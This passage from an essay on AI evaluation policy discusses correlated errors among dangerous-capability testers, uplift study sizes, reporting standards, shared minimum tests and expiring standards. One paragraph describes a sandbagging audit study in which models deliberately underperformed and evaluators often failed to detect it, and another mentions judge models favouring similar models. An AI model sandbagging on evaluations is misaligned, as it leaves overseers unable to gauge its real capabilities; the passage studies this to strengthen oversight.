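The weaker test in the last row misses twice as many dangerous models as the test in the second row, but it adds more protection because its errors are independent. A small institute with unusual expertise, such as knowledge of a language that other testers neglect, could therefore contribute more than a second large institute that uses the same methods as the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies similar reasoning to teams of people and AI systems, where uncorrelated errors matter most for reducing risk.

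Separate teams don't guarantee independent errors. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than independent errors would explain. The problem may be worse when testers rely on AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge scores models like itself more favourably. Two institutes that set different test questions could therefore overlook the same problems if they used similar models to mark the answers.

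Nobody knows how correlated existing dangerous capability tests are. To estimate this, researchers need models they know have the capability. *Would more model evals teams be good* proposes sending evaluators a mixture of ordinary models and models with planted problems, without telling them which is which.

Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a related exercise for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led from AISI. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Better prompts often failed to reveal the hidden ability, but further training on a single correct example revealed it. Two institutes that used only prompts could therefore both miss the ability, while a third that could train the model would probably find it. However, the training also improved some of the models that weren't deliberately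 underperforming, so it could raise false alarms.

An independent test of this kind needs the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe, which is more than most outsiders get.

The resources needed for a second test vary greatly. A second automated test may need only computing time and a few weeks of staff work once someone has written the questions. A second uplift study also needs many participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% statistical power. If 5% of people succeed without the model, a study with that power needs roughly 80 people in each group to detect a fivefold increase in the success rate, and more than 700 to detect a twofold increase.

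To save time, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This would also save money, but the prediction would miss whatever the benchmarks miss, so it shouldn't count as an independent second test.

### Common reports, different tests

One middle position is to standardize how testers work and what they disclose, but not the tests themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. It was written because developers often publish results from private tests with little documentation, or change public benchmarks without clearly explaining how.

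AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, focuses on evaluators' working conditions. It says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control. They should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors. The letter recommends AEF-1, an existing standard for such terms, and asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

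Standardizing how developers report their tests, rather than the tests themselves, avoids a shared blind spot in the test questions and gives developers no single test to train for. It also suits an immature field, because testers can describe a new method in the same format as an old one. However, a developer can still choose an easy test as long as it reports the test honestly. Readers may learn why two results differ without being able to tell which model is more dangerous. Such reports would also be a poor basis for an international limit.

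### A shared minimum with independent tests

Another possibility is to require a small common set of tests and at least one independent assessment. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests parts of such a system. Developers would agree on how to run public benchmarks and report the results jointly. They would also give their private tests to third parties, which could run them on other companies' models. The post cites Euro NCAP, which has published standardized crash test ratings since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because a good rating helps them sell cars.

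The common tests would make results comparable and stop developers from relying only on a lenient tester, while the independent assessment could find what the common tests miss. If the common tests set a low minimum, the second assessor can still apply a stricter test. But combining the two is the most expensive option. Incumbents could also write the common tests, and a developer that chose the second assessor could choose a lenient one. A regulator could reduce the risk of a lenient assessor by assigning assessors at random from an approved list.

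The benefit also depends on what happens when the assessments disagree. In the example above, two independent tests miss only 4% of dangerous models if an alarm from either triggers safeguards. If officials act only when both raise an alarm, the chance of missing a dangerous model is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

That is 36%, which is worse than using one test alone. A sensible compromise would be for a single alarm to trigger temporary safeguards and a closer investigation, so that false alarms don't delay many safe models.

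### Standards that expire

Governments could also adopt a standard for a limited time. *Governing the Rule Space* recommends sunset and review clauses, so that a temporary standard doesn't become permanent without review. It also suggests tying a standard's legal force to the maturity of the technology. Developers might at first only have to report their results on a new biology test, and passing it might become a condition of release only after the test had predicted people's performance in laboratory exercises. Lehane accepts the general principle, writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

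Expiry dates limit the damage from saturated tests and address the objection that methods are immature. They don't prevent shared blind spots while a standard is in force, and incumbents could still control each renewal. If a standard could lapse without a replacement, companies would also have an incentive to delay the new one. The rules could discourage this by requiring a fuller, more expensive assessment until a replacement was ready.

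Frequent changes also make it harder to follow trends or enforce a limit over several years. Before switching, testers could run the old and new versions of a test on the same models and use the results to convert scores between them. A quarterly cycle would suit automated tests, but many uplift studies would still be under way when their standard expired. Those studies would need a longer cycle, with an early review if a new kind of model made the tasks obsolete.
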